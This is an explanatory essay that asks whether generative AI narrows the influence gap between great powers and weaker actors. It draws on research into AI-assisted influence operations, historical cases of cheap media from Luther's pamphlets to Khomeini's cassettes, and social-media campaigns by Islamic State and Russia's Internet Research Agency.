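# Does Generative AI Shift Influence Power Toward Weak States and Non-State Actors?

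## What the question asks and how people answer it

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. It drew wide public attention after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within three years, one person with a powerful laptop could produce political messages in volumes that once required a staff of writers. States, armed groups and political movements have long competed to persuade people outside their control, and the richer side has usually been heard more. Making persuasive content easier to produce might bring weak states and non-state actors closer to the great powers in influence, or it might leave the gap unchanged or widen it.

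### Terms and actors

An influence operation is an organized effort to change what a target audience believes or does, often with its sponsor hidden. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) limits the term to covert or deceptive efforts. Under either definition, the sender can be anyone and the message can be true or false, so a true story spread by fake accounts still counts.

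Influence power is an actor's ability to change beliefs, behavior or decisions among people it does not govern. This excludes a government's influence over its own citizens. In 2021, for example, Twitter removed a campaign that supported the Tanzanian government and had used false copyright complaints against activists' accounts. The campaign was an influence operation, but influence over Tanzanians does not add to their government's influence power as defined here. The influence gap is the difference in influence power between a strong actor and a weak one.

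Great powers are states with global military, economic and media reach, chiefly the United States and China. Russia has less reach but long experience of influence operations. A weak actor has far fewer resources than the opponent it is trying to influence or resist, so weakness depends on the opponent. Iran, whose Lego-style videos circulated during the 2026 war, is weak compared with the United States but much stronger than the exile groups that oppose it. Non-state actors are armed groups, movements, firms and individuals that no government directs. They include Google as well as lone operators with laptops, so power could move from states to non-state actors without any weak actor gaining.

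### What an operation needs

Messages are only part of an influence operation. Its operators also have to invent and maintain personas, such as fake journalists or fake concerned citizens, to publish the material. They need distribution, meaning the accounts, followers, news outlets, advertising and recommendation systems that put content in front of an audience. They have to know that audience and have some credibility with it. They also have to be able to keep going for months or years while platforms delete their accounts.

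Generative AI has cut the cost of content more than the other costs of an influence operation. Goldstein and colleagues describe how investigators used to recognize foreign operators by misused idioms, recurring grammatical errors, or identical text across many accounts. A language model can remove most of these traces very cheaply.

Generative AI has made only part of the work of running fake personas easier. Russian military intelligence once ran a front called the Inside Syria Media Center, whose invented journalists began to plagiarize one another. An editor who had received one of their articles noticed and began to investigate. A language model that writes original text in a consistent voice makes this mistake less likely, but it does not provide accounts that have a history and real followers. Olejnik (2025) argues in *AI Propaganda factories with language models* that the hard part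 is now to "seed, scale, and sustain believable personas over time".

Distribution has changed much less. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that the bottleneck is the cost of reaching people, not the cost of producing content. Reaching people can be very expensive. Simon and Altay (2025) report in *Don't Panic Yet* that online campaign advertising on Google and Meta alone came to $1.35 billion in the 2024 US presidential election. An actor without money depends instead on organic engagement, the free views and shares that come from real people, and cannot get it on demand.

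Researchers differ on how much generative AI can reveal about an audience. In *It's the Algorithm, Stupid* (2025), a commentary for the British defense think tank RUSI, Matt Freear argues that chatbot-based systems can analyze an audience, write for it and distribute the result, work that communications firms used to divide among specialists. Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in 2023 that language models hold no direct information about individual users. Both claims can be true, because a model can pick up how a community talks from public text, while the records of who clicked on what belong to the platforms and to whoever can buy them.

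AI can also make content look credible by giving it a professional tone or references that seem scholarly. A reputation takes longer to build, and using AI can even damage it. Freear reports that supporters of an Islamic State affiliate objected when a media channel friendly to the group introduced AI-generated newsreaders.

Generative AI somewhat improves the staying power of influence operations, because a small team can do more and because no AI company can cut off operators who use open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models without the maker seeing how they are used. Operators still use servers, network proxies and posting schedules, and *AI Propaganda Factories* (Olejnik, 2025), a shorter account for general readers, advises investigators to track those.

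### How a tool for everyone can change a gap

Suppose a strong actor starts with 100 units of influence power and a weak one with 10. Nobody can measure influence power this way, but these imaginary units help show what "narrowing the gap" could mean.

| Effect of AI | Strong actor | Weak actor | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Each gains 20 units | 120 | 30 | 4 | 90 |
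| Each doubles | 200 | 20 | 10 | 180 |
| Strong doubles, weak triples | 200 | 30 | 6.7 | 170 |
| Strong triples, weak doubles | 300 | 20 | 15 | 280 |

If AI doubles the strong actor's power and triples the weak one's, the ratio between them falls by a third while the difference nearly doubles. People who think AI narrows the gap and people who think it widens it could both cite that result. The ratio is probably the better guide when two sides compete for the same audience, because any attention one side gains, the other loses. But both measures may be irrelevant to a small group that only has to make a foreign military presence unpopular. It needs to reach some threshold of its own, and tripling its power may be enough.

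Actors can gain different amounts from generative AI because they lack different things. An armed group with devoted followers but only two translators gains a lot from machine translation, while one with forty good writers and no audience gains almost nothing. A great power saves on salaries and can spend the money on advertising, unless caution and bureaucracy keep it from using AI at all. If everyone publishes more but audiences have no more time for it, part of each gain cancels out.

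### Four measures of success

Claims about AI and influence often confuse four things: output, views, changed opinions and changed decisions. Output, the number of posts or videos, is the easiest to count but the weakest evidence of influence. Clicks and shares are the usual evidence of views, but Goldstein and colleagues call these engagement figures an inadequate measure of social influence.

Opinions are harder to trace. In the 1980s the Soviet Union spread the story that the US government had created HIV in a laboratory, and a 2005 study found that 27% of African Americans believed it. Goldstein and colleagues cite this as a case of clear impact, but the figure does not show how many people believed the story because of the Soviet campaign and how many had their own reasons to distrust American medicine.

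Most sponsors ultimately want to influence decisions, such as a vote, a protest or a withdrawal of troops. Decisions can remain unchanged even when the other measures rise. Simon and Altay describe a campaign that showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. They also cite research finding that fact-checks reliably reduce false beliefs but barely change how people feel about a candidate or intend to vote.

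Some operations try to bury an awkward story under other material or leave people unsure whom to trust, rather than persuade anybody. They succeed when an opinion fails to form, which is even harder to detect than persuasion. Sponsors' own accounts are also unreliable. Goldstein and colleagues point out that intelligence agencies have exaggerated the effects of their operations to gain status and funding.

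### The forecast of January 2023

The expectation that language models would bring new actors into influence operations predates ChatGPT. In October 2021, researchers from OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop with 30 specialists in AI and disinformation. The workshop led to a report by Goldstein and colleagues, published in January 2023.

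They forecast that cheaper text would attract a larger and more diverse group of propagandists, and that hired firms that automated their writing would gain an advantage. Political actors were already turning to such firms, and an AI company would find it hard to refuse a marketing agency with plenty of legitimate business. Existing campaigns would grow, operators who knew little of the target's language or culture would write more convincingly, and small groups could make themselves look much larger. Propagandists might eventually use chatbots to persuade people one at a time.

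Two small episodes had already provided some evidence of this. A Harvard medical student submitted machine-written comments to the state of Idaho about its Medicaid program, and volunteers could not tell them from comments by people. Another researcher trained a freely available model on posts from the forum 4chan and published more than 30,000 of its messages there.

Goldstein and colleagues called the exercise speculative. They were highly confident only that language models would be useful for influence operations, and did not predict that the newcomers would succeed. They also thought that adapting a model through further training was probably beyond most individuals, though feasible for any state and for many firms. One of their open questions was when easy-to-use text generators would reach the public, which the release of ChatGPT answered before the report came out.

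### Four answers

People have since answered the larger question in four broad ways. Few of them write directly about the influence gap. Most write about what models can do, how elections turn out or how much power technology companies hold, and their views on weak and strong actors follow from that.

One answer is that AI makes weak and strong actors more equal in their power to influence. Olejnik comes closest to this view when he writes that automated production of influence content is "within reach of both large and small actors". He bases this on an experiment with small models on ordinary hardware. His best reason is that the necessary models are already public, so an individual can run one at home without a company monitoring its use, and later restrictions cannot recall the copies. A small organization or one person can now do work that once required a well-resourced team. His claim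 is about the capacity to produce and sustain political messages, and he did not measure whether the messages persuade.

Others expect the advantage to go to actors that already have data, money and organization. In *The AI power paradox*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman (2023) argue that most countries lack both the money and the know-how to compete for leadership in AI, and that their dependence on a few rich companies and states may worsen existing imbalances. Goldstein and colleagues compare an influence operation to a marketing campaign, whose success depends on resources and on getting content in front of the target. If every side has the same language model, the advantage goes to those with assets that can't be downloaded, such as records of how audiences responded to earlier messages, which a propagandist could use to train a better model.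 Even Olejnik observes that well-funded actors can run far larger open models on their own premises.

A third view is that AI changes little because people's attention and demand limit the influence of misinformation. Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that extra misinformation matters only if people want more than they can find, and they can already find plenty. Most people see very little of it, while a small group of strong partisans consumes most of it. For AI to shift the balance in favor of misleading content, it would have to raise that content's appeal 20 to 100 times as much as it raises the appeal of reliable content. They concede that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies, which seriously limits how well it applies to weak states.

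Two of them, Simon and Altay, returned to the subject after the elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half the world's population could vote. They concluded that the predicted effects had not appeared and that politicians' willingness to lie had mattered far more. They also relied on older research, including an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections.

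Newer experiments cast doubt on this view. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes a test on more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional ads tested in 2016 and 2020. A chatbot arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points, which David Rand, one of the researchers, called "shockingly large". Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, accepts that chatbots can change minds in experiments but doubts that the results carry over to elections. In the large British study he discusses, participants were paid to talk to the chatbot, whereas a real campaign would first have to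 get people to start the conversation.

The fourth answer is that power moves to the platforms and AI companies. Bremmer and Suleyman describe a "technopolar" order, in which technology companies hold the kind of power in their own domains that states once held. Outside China, they wrote in 2023, a handful of firms decided what AI models could do and who could use them. They acknowledged that cheap open models might spread beyond those firms' control, but argued that this change would also happen outside government. On this view, an insurgent group and a foreign ministry can each publish only if whoever runs the feed or the chatbot allows it.

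Bremmer has since revised his view. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* (2025), he sees company power and state power fusing in the United States, while in China the firms serve the Communist Party and most other countries are caught between the two. His example of dependence is Ukraine, which Elon Musk's Starlink satellites kept online in 2022 but which later could not get Musk to extend coverage to Crimea for a strike on Russian ships. Adam Segal warns in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* (2026) that companies in a dispute over taxes or content moderation could cut a weaker state off from data, computing power or models. Some governments have responded with plans for "digital sovereignty", meaning more national control over such resources, which *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) examines. But in August 2026, in *Lack of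 AI governance is a real threat*, Bremmer was still asking why almost nobody was governing AI.

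## Pamphlets, radio and cassettes: who gained from earlier cheap media

Like generative AI, printing in the sixteenth century, radio in the twentieth and the audio cassette in the 1970s made persuasion cheaper. Historians know how the struggles fought with these earlier technologies ended. The effect on weak actors depended on who could produce, distribute and block the material, and some advantages lasted only a few years.

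### Luther's pamphlets

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. In its first decades the press did established powers little harm, and they used it heavily. The Catholic Church was one of the biggest early customers, as Rubin recounts in *Printing and Protestants* (2012). The Church ordered indulgences, which promised relief from punishment for sins, and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks. Publicists at the court of Emperor Maximilian I presented a two-headed child born in 1495 as a good omen for his family.

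In 1517 Martin Luther, a professor at Wittenberg, circulated 95 theses against abuses in the Church, which began the Protestant Reformation. Earlier heretics such as John Wycliffe and Jan Hus had also written books, but Luther was the first condemned heretic who could have his printed quickly and cheaply, as Bagchi notes in *Printing, Propaganda, and Public Opinion*.

The pamphlet was the typical publication of the Reformation. *Printing, Propaganda, and Martin Luther* (Edwards, 1994) describes a typical one as about 32 small pages without a hard cover. It cost around eight pennies, a third of a journeyman's daily wage or the price of a hen. Peddlers sold pamphlets in taverns and on street corners, and hid them under their clothes when the authorities appeared. Carrying paper overland was expensive, printing was cheap and copyright did not exist, so texts spread mainly through reprinting.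 A Strasbourg printer who saw demand for a Wittenberg pamphlet would set it in type again and sell it locally. Luther needed no money for distribution because others reprinted and sold his work in the hope of profit.

Printers in the German-speaking lands issued roughly 10,000 pamphlet editions between 1500 and 1530, according to an estimate that Edwards uses. Nearly three quarters of them, at least 6.6 million copies, appeared between 1520 and 1526. Luther wrote about a fifth of all the editions. Edwards's count of Luther's printings, including reprints but not Bibles, shows how fast they multiplied and how soon Luther turned from Latin to German.

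| Year | Printings of Luther's works | Share in German |
|---|---|---|
| 1517 | 6 | 33% |
| 1518 | 87 | 47% |
| 1520 | 275 | 85% |
| 1521 | 174 | 78% |
| 1522 | 248 | 95% |
| 1523 | 390 | 89% |
| 1525 | 237 | 89% |
| 1528 | 64 | 94% |

Print also gave an audience to people who had rarely had one. Of 94 lay writers of propaganda pamphlets between 1519 and 1530, about 40% were artisans, popular poets or middling townspeople, and six were women. But one author, Luther, took most of the attention. Between 1518 and 1525 his works went through 1,465 printings in German, more than those of the 17 other leading reformers combined. Andreas Karlstadt, the next most published reformer, had 125.

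Skeptics about the importance of print point out that perhaps 5 to 10% of the population could read. Even in cities the share was perhaps 30%, so most people must have heard the new ideas rather than read them. Edwards replies that several million pamphlets for a population of 12 million suggest more readers than historians had assumed. The two positions are compatible, since pamphlets also reached people who could not read. Peddlers turned the contents into short songs, and drinkers in Basel's taverns listened to improvised sermons out of books.

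Preachers were the most important go-betweens. According to Rubin, a small group of educated priests and scholars usually brought the Reformation to a city, and most of them held posts in the established Church. They could read a pamphlet during the week and preach its message on Sunday. Luther's movement thus spread in large part through the Church it was attacking.

Reformers also used personas. About thirty pamphlets appeared under the names of self-described peasants, and the historian Miriam Chrisman assumes that educated clergy wrote them. Around half of all Reformation pamphlets left out the author, printer, place or date. Bagchi suggests that these omissions protected people from prosecution and perhaps also gave the impression of strong popular support.

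### What the city records show

It is hard to judge from pamphlet numbers whether print caused the Reformation to spread or merely accompanied it. Printers settled in large towns with many readers, and such towns may have become Protestant or stayed Catholic for other reasons. In Rubin's sample of European cities, those with a press were, if anything, slightly less likely to turn Protestant than those without one.

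Rubin therefore looked for differences in printing that had nothing to do with religion. Printing had spread outward from Mainz, so cities closer to Mainz tended to get a press earlier. Rubin used only the variation in printing that distance from Mainz predicted. He also accounted for each city's size, universities, bishops, trade links and self-government, and for its distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, where the main reformers preached. By this method, having a press by 1500 made a city 52.1 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1530. The effect shrank to 43.6 points by 1560 and 28.7 by 1600. The published version, Rubin (2014), gives at least 29 points for 1600.

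These are very large effects, considering that only about a third of German-speaking cities had turned Protestant by 1530. The estimates assume that distance from Mainz influenced religion only through printing. The cities around Mainz may have differed from distant ones in other ways, for instance in the number of small rulers who shared power, and Rubin's controls can account for only some of these differences. A more direct comparison gives a weaker result. Among German-speaking cities, 43% of those that printed a religious pamphlet before 1530 converted, against 30% of the others, a difference that chance could explain.

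*Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2015) examines how the ownership of presses affected what they printed, using more than 108,000 publications from German-speaking Europe between 1450 and 1600. It rates how Protestant or Catholic the religious works were, using statistical methods developed for texts such as tweets. Before 1517, printing had reached only 55 of the more than 190 towns in the study, and half of those had no more than two firms. One additional firm on the eve of the Reformation was associated with about 20% more Protestant content.

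Open-mindedness might explain why some cities had both more competition among printers and more Protestant printing. To test this, Dittmar and Seabold used the deaths of master printers, which changed the number of competitors at chance times, and found the same pattern. Competition also predicted which cities later wrote the Reformation into law, strongly in cities under a feudal lord and fairly weakly in the self-governing free cities.

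They suggest a commercial reason. A town's only printer usually got the council's official work and did not want to lose it. Known city printers were not among the early supporters of the Reformation. Their competitors had less to lose and needed something different to sell. Dittmar and Seabold later wrote in the LSE Business Review that an additional printer also lowered local book prices by 25%.

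A town with one press had the same technology as a town with three, but its authorities could put pressure on every press owner. Nearly every actor eventually gets access to a cheap medium, so the competition study is more useful than Rubin's for judging who gains from one.

### Bans, rebuttals and the gains of princes

The Church and the emperor tried to suppress Luther's writings. The Edict of Worms condemned him in 1521 and banned his books. Printings of his works fell that year but had more than doubled by 1523. Enforcement depended on local rulers, who disagreed about Luther.

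Duke Georg of Saxony, a convinced Catholic, did enforce a ban in his own lands. The printers of Leipzig had been Luther's leading publishers until 1521, when the duke stopped them. In 1524 the city council complained that they faced ruin. The printers had plenty of Catholic treatises, but these were, in the council's words, "desired by no one and cannot even be given away". The duke's ban did not reach Wittenberg, which was under another prince, and the presses there kept working.

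Blocking was more effective where one authority controlled more of the territory and punished more harshly. Rubin reports that the Habsburg rulers of the Low Countries burned nearly 2,000 Protestants between 1523 and 1555, and what is now Belgium stayed Catholic. Italy's cities also stayed Catholic, although Italy had taken up printing as eagerly as Germany in the 1470s, so access to presses was not enough to make a city Protestant.

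The Church could print replies on the same machines at the same prices. Yet during Luther's lifetime, presses in the German-speaking lands issued nearly five times as many German works by him as by all his Catholic opponents together. Edwards explains that this was partly because Catholic writers objected to arguing about doctrine before ordinary people, and answering Luther in cheap German pamphlets meant doing so. They also preferred learned treatises, while the reformers favored sermons and lively dialogues. The petition from Leipzig points to a simpler reason, that customers did not want the Catholic works. This fits Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument about AI that demand limits what extra supply can achieve.

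The reformers' advantage in print was brief. The flood of publications ended abruptly after 1525, according to the University of Oregon's *The Media Revolution and Reformation*. By then Luther was also losing control of the message. In 1524 Karlstadt, whom most readers had seen as his ally, attacked him in print over the meaning of the Lord's Supper. Nobody, including Luther, could stop the reprinting of his books. He had started to mark authorized editions with a hard-to-imitate woodcut emblem. In 1525 he complained that printers copied his books so fast and so badly that he no longer recognized them.

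The religious change outlasted the pamphlets, but rulers took much of the material gain. *Religious Competition and Reallocation* (Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman, 2018) documents that secular authorities acquired enormous wealth from the monasteries that closed. Before the Reformation, the Church gave rulers legitimacy in return for control over resources. Once a second church competed to supply that legitimacy, rulers could demand better terms. The Reformation narrowed the gap in influence between Martin Luther, a Wittenberg professor, and the pope, and it also strengthened many princes.

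### Radio in Germany

Radio made listening cheap, but broadcasting still took an expensive transmitter that a government could easily find and take over. Unlike pamphlet buyers, who could reprint what they bought, people who bought a radio could only listen.

*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) examines Germany as control of radio passed from the Weimar government to the Nazis. Under the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the world wars, the government controlled political broadcasting and kept the Nazis off the air. From 1929 it also broadcast pro-government news. Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and the Nazis controlled radio during the campaign for the last competitive election that March.

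The researchers compared places with strong and weak radio signals across successive elections. While the Weimar government ran the broadcasts, support for the Nazis grew more slowly where reception was good. The effect reversed in the campaign of early 1933, once the Nazis controlled radio. Radio later helped the party recruit members and encouraged ordinary Germans to denounce Jews to the authorities. This propaganda worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism, and it reduced support for the Nazi message where antisemitism had been weak.

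The reversal is strong evidence that radio affected votes. If places with good reception had been more hostile to the Nazis for some other reason, that hostility should not have disappeared within weeks of Hitler's appointment. However, election results by area cannot show which individual listeners changed their minds. The government also had radio, the most modern medium of its day, to itself, but this only slowed the Nazis, and the government still lost to them. The Nazis were better organized on the ground, and their share of the vote rose from 18% in September 1930 to 37% in July 1932 with the help of rallies, newspapers and local party branches.

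### Radio in Rwanda

The Rwandan radio station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority before and during the genocide of 1994, in which 800,000 to a million people died. RTLM was formally a private, non-state broadcaster, but The Journalist's Resource, a guide to research for reporters, calls it a key outlet for the Hutu-led government. Li (2004) argues that it helped the Rwandan state use people's everyday habit of listening to the radio to further the genocide.

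*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) gives the best-known estimate of RTLM's effect. Rwanda's hills block radio signals, so some villages could receive the station while others nearby could not. In his 2009 draft, Yanagizawa combined data on reception with the number of people prosecuted for genocide crimes in each village. The published paper attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the violence, to the station. Broadcasts also increased militia killings in neighboring villages, and this indirect effect was larger than the effect in villages with reception. Some of the station's influence apparently spread by word of mouth or by example, as Luther's had.

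The political scientist Scott Straus had earlier rejected the idea that RTLM was a main cause. For *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), he examined who could hear the station, when the killing began and what the broadcasts said, and he interviewed perpetrators. He concluded that the radio mattered only in combination with a wider context of violence. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, he points out that the common view of RTLM has had practical consequences. The United Nations tribunal for Rwanda convicted two radio journalists and a print journalist of inciting genocide, the first such convictions by an international court since the Nuremberg trials.

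The two findings are compatible. If broadcasts caused 10% of the violence, other causes account for 90%, and the estimate doesn't show whether broadcasts would have had any effect in a peaceful country. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II*, a political scientist's comment on the draft, makes a similar point.

A later critic, Gordon Danning, doubts the 10% figure itself. His *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that 'hate speech' causes violence*, published by FIRE, an American free-speech organization with an interest in the answer, introduces an article that questions whether the station contributed meaningfully at all. The objection is that people who could receive the station may not have listened to it, because they had few radio sets or preferred something else. This is a fair warning, but low listenership alone would make the measured effect smaller.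 A large effect could be explained away only if the hills mattered in some other way, for example by making some villages harder for militias to reach.

Neither RTLM nor Nazi radio after January 1933 gave its sponsor influence power in the sense used here, because the main audience lived under the sponsor's own rule. The two cases do show that broadcasting tends to serve those who already hold power. RTLM worked alongside an army, militias and local officials, and it stopped broadcasting in July 1994, when Tutsi-led rebels won the war. The rebels had their own radio station, but they took the country by military force.

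### Khomeini's cassettes

The audio cassette worked more like the pamphlet than the radio. In the 1970s, anyone with two ordinary tape recorders could copy a recording, and each copy could be copied in turn.

Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, a senior cleric, had lived in exile since 1964 for opposing the shah of Iran, whose government controlled radio and television. From late 1977, according to PBS (2004), a large network of student supporters inside and outside Iran circulated Khomeini's sermons on cassette, first from the Iraqi city of Najaf and later from Paris, along with hand-printed leaflets. The tapes called for the overthrow of the monarchy and became the main link between the leaders abroad and the growing religious opposition at home. The monarchy fell on 11 February 1979.

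Travelers and students carried recordings of Khomeini into Iran, and after he moved to France in October 1978, helpers in Tehran could also record him over the telephone. Volunteers copied the tapes, and mosques and bazaar merchants passed them on. People listened in groups, and local preachers repeated the message in their own sermons. The police could confiscate any cassette they found, but that did not remove the copies already made from it.

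The standard study, *Small Media, Big Revolution* (Sreberny-Mohammadi and Mohammadi, 1994), calls the cassettes and leaflets "small media". It argues that they mobilized people under a repressive government because they combined new technology with forms of communication deeply rooted in Iranian culture. Taped sermons had a familiar style and came from a religious authority whom many listeners already trusted. They also reached the many Iranians who could not read.

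The movement relied on mosques as well as tapes. The mosques brought people together every week, had preachers whom the neighborhood knew, and had ties to merchants who could pay for printing and support strikers. The shah had banned or taken over parties and unions, but closing the mosques would have offended most of the country. In 1978 the custom of mourning the dead on the fortieth day gave the movement a series of dates for new protests, where more people were often killed, leading to another mourning day. The shah's secular opponents could buy the same tape recorders, but they had no comparable places to gather.

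The government also helped to open the channel. PBS links the start of the cassette campaign to the shah's relaxation of some political controls in 1977. A later attempt to close the channel backfired when Iraq, after pressure from the shah, expelled Khomeini in October 1978. In France he gained reliable telephones and daily access to the world's press.

The evidence on cassettes is thinner than on print or radio. Nobody has compared towns that received many tapes with towns that received few, as Rubin did for presses. Oil strikes, economic trouble and the shah's hesitation also weakened the monarchy. The tapes clearly carried Khomeini's instructions to people who acted on them, but it is impossible to say whether the revolution would have failed without them.

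Cassettes served Khomeini as a tool of the weak against the strong for little more than a year. After February 1979, his side had the state's radio and television, and its opponents had to rely on small media. An essay in Tehran Bureau traces the opposition's use of small media from the cassettes of 1978 to Iranian blogs and social media.

### Cheap copying and control of the channel

People who received a pamphlet or cassette could copy it cheaply, and authorities struggled to stop it from spreading because none could reach all the printers of the Holy Roman Empire or all the tape recorders in Iran. Radio reached more people at once, but every broadcast had to pass through a transmitter, and whoever controlled the transmitter decided what listeners heard.

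The challengers who gained most from cheap copying already had a network to spread their message, and their opponents could not close the channel. Luther had sympathetic preachers and competing printers, and Khomeini had mosques and students. But a network did not guarantee success. The Catholic Church had pulpits in every German town and access to the same presses, yet it lost many of those towns to a message that people preferred.

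The press and the cassette made it cheaper to copy a sermon that somebody had already composed, while generative AI makes it cheaper to compose new ones. Online copying was almost free before ChatGPT appeared. But the online channel often belongs to a company that can remove accounts, as Twitter did with those of Islamic State's supporters. In that respect, an operation that depends on one platform is more like a broadcaster using someone else's transmitter than a peddler selling pamphlets.

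The historical record also favors challengers who won, such as Luther and Khomeini, because movements that printed or taped their message and then disappeared left few records. The German Peasants' War of 1524 to 1526 is one failure that did leave records. The rebels had their demands in print, but Luther opposed them and the princes' armies crushed them. Collectors also tended to keep pamphlets by famous authors, as Bagchi warns, so Luther's dominance may look greater today than it did at the time.

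Rubin's study and Dittmar and Seabold's avoid part of this problem because their data include cities that stayed Catholic. Adena and colleagues also avoid part of it, because they observed the same party with and without control of the radio. But all of them studied movements that became powerful enough to attract historians. Their results help explain what made a cheap medium useful to such a movement. Researchers would also need a count of the weak challengers who tried to use a cheap medium and failed, which nobody has, to estimate how often such challengers succeed.

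## Social media before generative AI: Islamic State and the Internet Research Agency

By the early 2010s anyone with a phone could publish worldwide for free, and platforms such as Twitter and Facebook showed popular posts to strangers. Two very different organizations used these platforms to reach foreigners. Islamic State, also called ISIS, was an armed group that seized parts of Iraq and Syria and declared a caliphate there in June 2014. The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was a St. Petersburg company, funded by a Russian government contractor, whose employees posed as Americans online.

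### Islamic State's network on Twitter

Berger and Morgan (2015), in *The ISIS Twitter Census*, estimated that Islamic State's supporters used at least 46,000 Twitter accounts in the autumn of 2014, or about one for every 6,000 of Twitter's 284 million monthly users. Most had small audiences. In a sample of 20,000 accounts, half had 177 followers or fewer, and about 44% of all followers belonged to the same network. No open supporter had more than 50,000 followers, while President Obama had 54.6 million.

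The group made up for this with coordination. Much of its success came from 500 to 2,000 very active accounts. Its strategy documents called the owners of these accounts the *mujtahidun*, or industrious ones. Members with small, inconspicuous accounts uploaded a new video to file-sharing sites and posted the link. The *mujtahidun* then tweeted the link repeatedly in a short time, until the video's hashtag trended on Twitter and the material appeared in search results. Pictures of murdered hostages thus reached people who had never looked for them.

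Supporters also used simple automation. Thousands of them signed up for an app called the Dawn of Good Tidings, which at its peak sent tens of thousands of tweets a day from their accounts. Twitter's own suggestions of whom to follow helped too. Berger had found in 2013 that once a user followed one or two jihadist supporters, these suggestions made it easy to discover more.

The campaign clearly brought Islamic State attention. Berger and Morgan write that it had an "outsized impact on how the world perceives it". It is much less certain how many recruits the group gained. They report that it used social media to attract recruits and inspire attacks by individuals, but they do not count the recruits or the attacks. Some attackers, including those who struck in Canada in October 2014, had been deeply involved in the group's online networks, while others, such as a man who attacked New York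 police with a hatchet, had less visible ties. A recruit who followed the group on Twitter may also have joined for other reasons, so the size of the network is weak evidence of how many people it persuaded.

### What mass suspension did

Twitter shut down the Dawn of Good Tidings app in June 2014, which silenced thousands of accounts overnight, and in September it began suspending Islamic State supporters in large numbers. By January 2015 it had removed only 3.4% of the accounts in Berger and Morgan's sample. Yet use of the group's main hashtag fell from 40,000 or more tweets a day in September to fewer than 5,000 on a typical day in February, and many of those came from opponents.

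Suspending such a small share of accounts could have a large effect because those accounts did most of the spreading. The suspended users had tweeted three times as often as the others and received nine times as many retweets. Many who returned under new names were probably suspended again, and the 3.4% does not include those suspensions. Berger and Morgan could not cleanly compare the network before and after the suspensions, which began just as they started collecting data. But supporters described the effect as "devastating" in their strategy documents and devoted more than 8% of their activity to rebuilding the network.

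Twitter went much further over the next two years. *Disrupting Daesh* (Conway, Khawaja and colleagues, 2018) tracked 722 pro-Islamic State accounts in early 2017 and compared them with the earlier sample.

| Accounts supporting Islamic State | Autumn 2014 | Early 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of followers | 177 | 14 |
| Median number of accounts followed | 257 | 33 |
| Share suspended within four to five months | 3.4% | at least 63% |

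The two teams selected accounts differently, so the fall in followers is only approximate. Islamic State was also losing territory by 2017, which may have discouraged some supporters, but discouragement cannot explain how quickly the accounts disappeared. More than a quarter were gone within five days of their creation, compared with less than 1% of the accounts that supported other jihadist groups.

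The difference between groups persisted. A later study by the same team found that Twitter suspended 94% of the accounts supporting Islamic State but only 10% of those supporting the Taliban, according to a case study for REF, Britain's national assessment of university research. The Taliban were using the same free service for a similar purpose, but they kept most of their accounts because Twitter put less effort into removing them.

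Despite account suspensions, people who already wanted Islamic State propaganda could still find it. On 3 April 2017, Conway and colleagues found 153 accounts spreading links to that day's official propaganda, including 50 that seemed to exist only for this purpose. About two thirds of the 153 were gone by midnight on 4 April, but by then supporters were creating new accounts for the next day's material.

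Islamic State mainly lost access to people who were not already supporters. Its supporters moved to the messaging service Telegram, which had fewer users and where joining a channel could require an invitation that soon expired. Those who remained in contact may have become more committed. Berger and Morgan had warned that isolating supporters could speed up their radicalization by exposing them to fewer outside voices. Free distribution had made a fairly small network visible around the world within a year or two, and one company's decision removed most of that visibility.

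### A company posing as Americans

The IRA had paid staff and managers. *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, the U.S. Department of Justice's February 2018 indictment, alleges that the company employed hundreds of people and had departments for graphics, data analysis and search-engine optimization. By July 2016, more than 80 of them worked on the American project. The main funder was Concord, a group of companies that belonged to the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin and held Russian government contracts.

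By September 2016, the monthly budget for what Concord called Project Lakhta exceeded 73 million rubles, or more than $1.25 million. This money also paid for operations targeting Russians and people in other countries, although news reports often treat it as the cost of interfering in the US election. A later charge against the project's alleged accountant gives a similar monthly figure. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Charged with Interfering in U.S. Political System*, the proposed budget from January 2016 to June 2018 was over $35 million, or a little under $1.2 million a month, and only a portion of it went to operations against the United States.

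Writers' salaries were a modest part of the cost. Meduza's *Russian journalists publish massive investigation into St. Petersburg troll factory's U.S. operations* (2017), which summarizes an investigation by the Russian business outlet RBC, puts salaries on the American desk at $1,400 to $2,100 a month each, or $112,000 to $168,000 a month for 80 people. A language model would have saved Concord some of this money, but it would not have helped Concord gain an audience any sooner.

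The Internet Research Agency's staff spent years learning about their audience and building personas. In June 2014 two employees lied about their jobs to get US visas, then toured nine states, including Texas and Michigan, to gather information. The "specialists" who ran the accounts worked day and night shifts to match American time zones and had lists of US holidays. An activist in Texas, who thought the staff were Americans, advised them to concentrate on "purple states", where either party could win.

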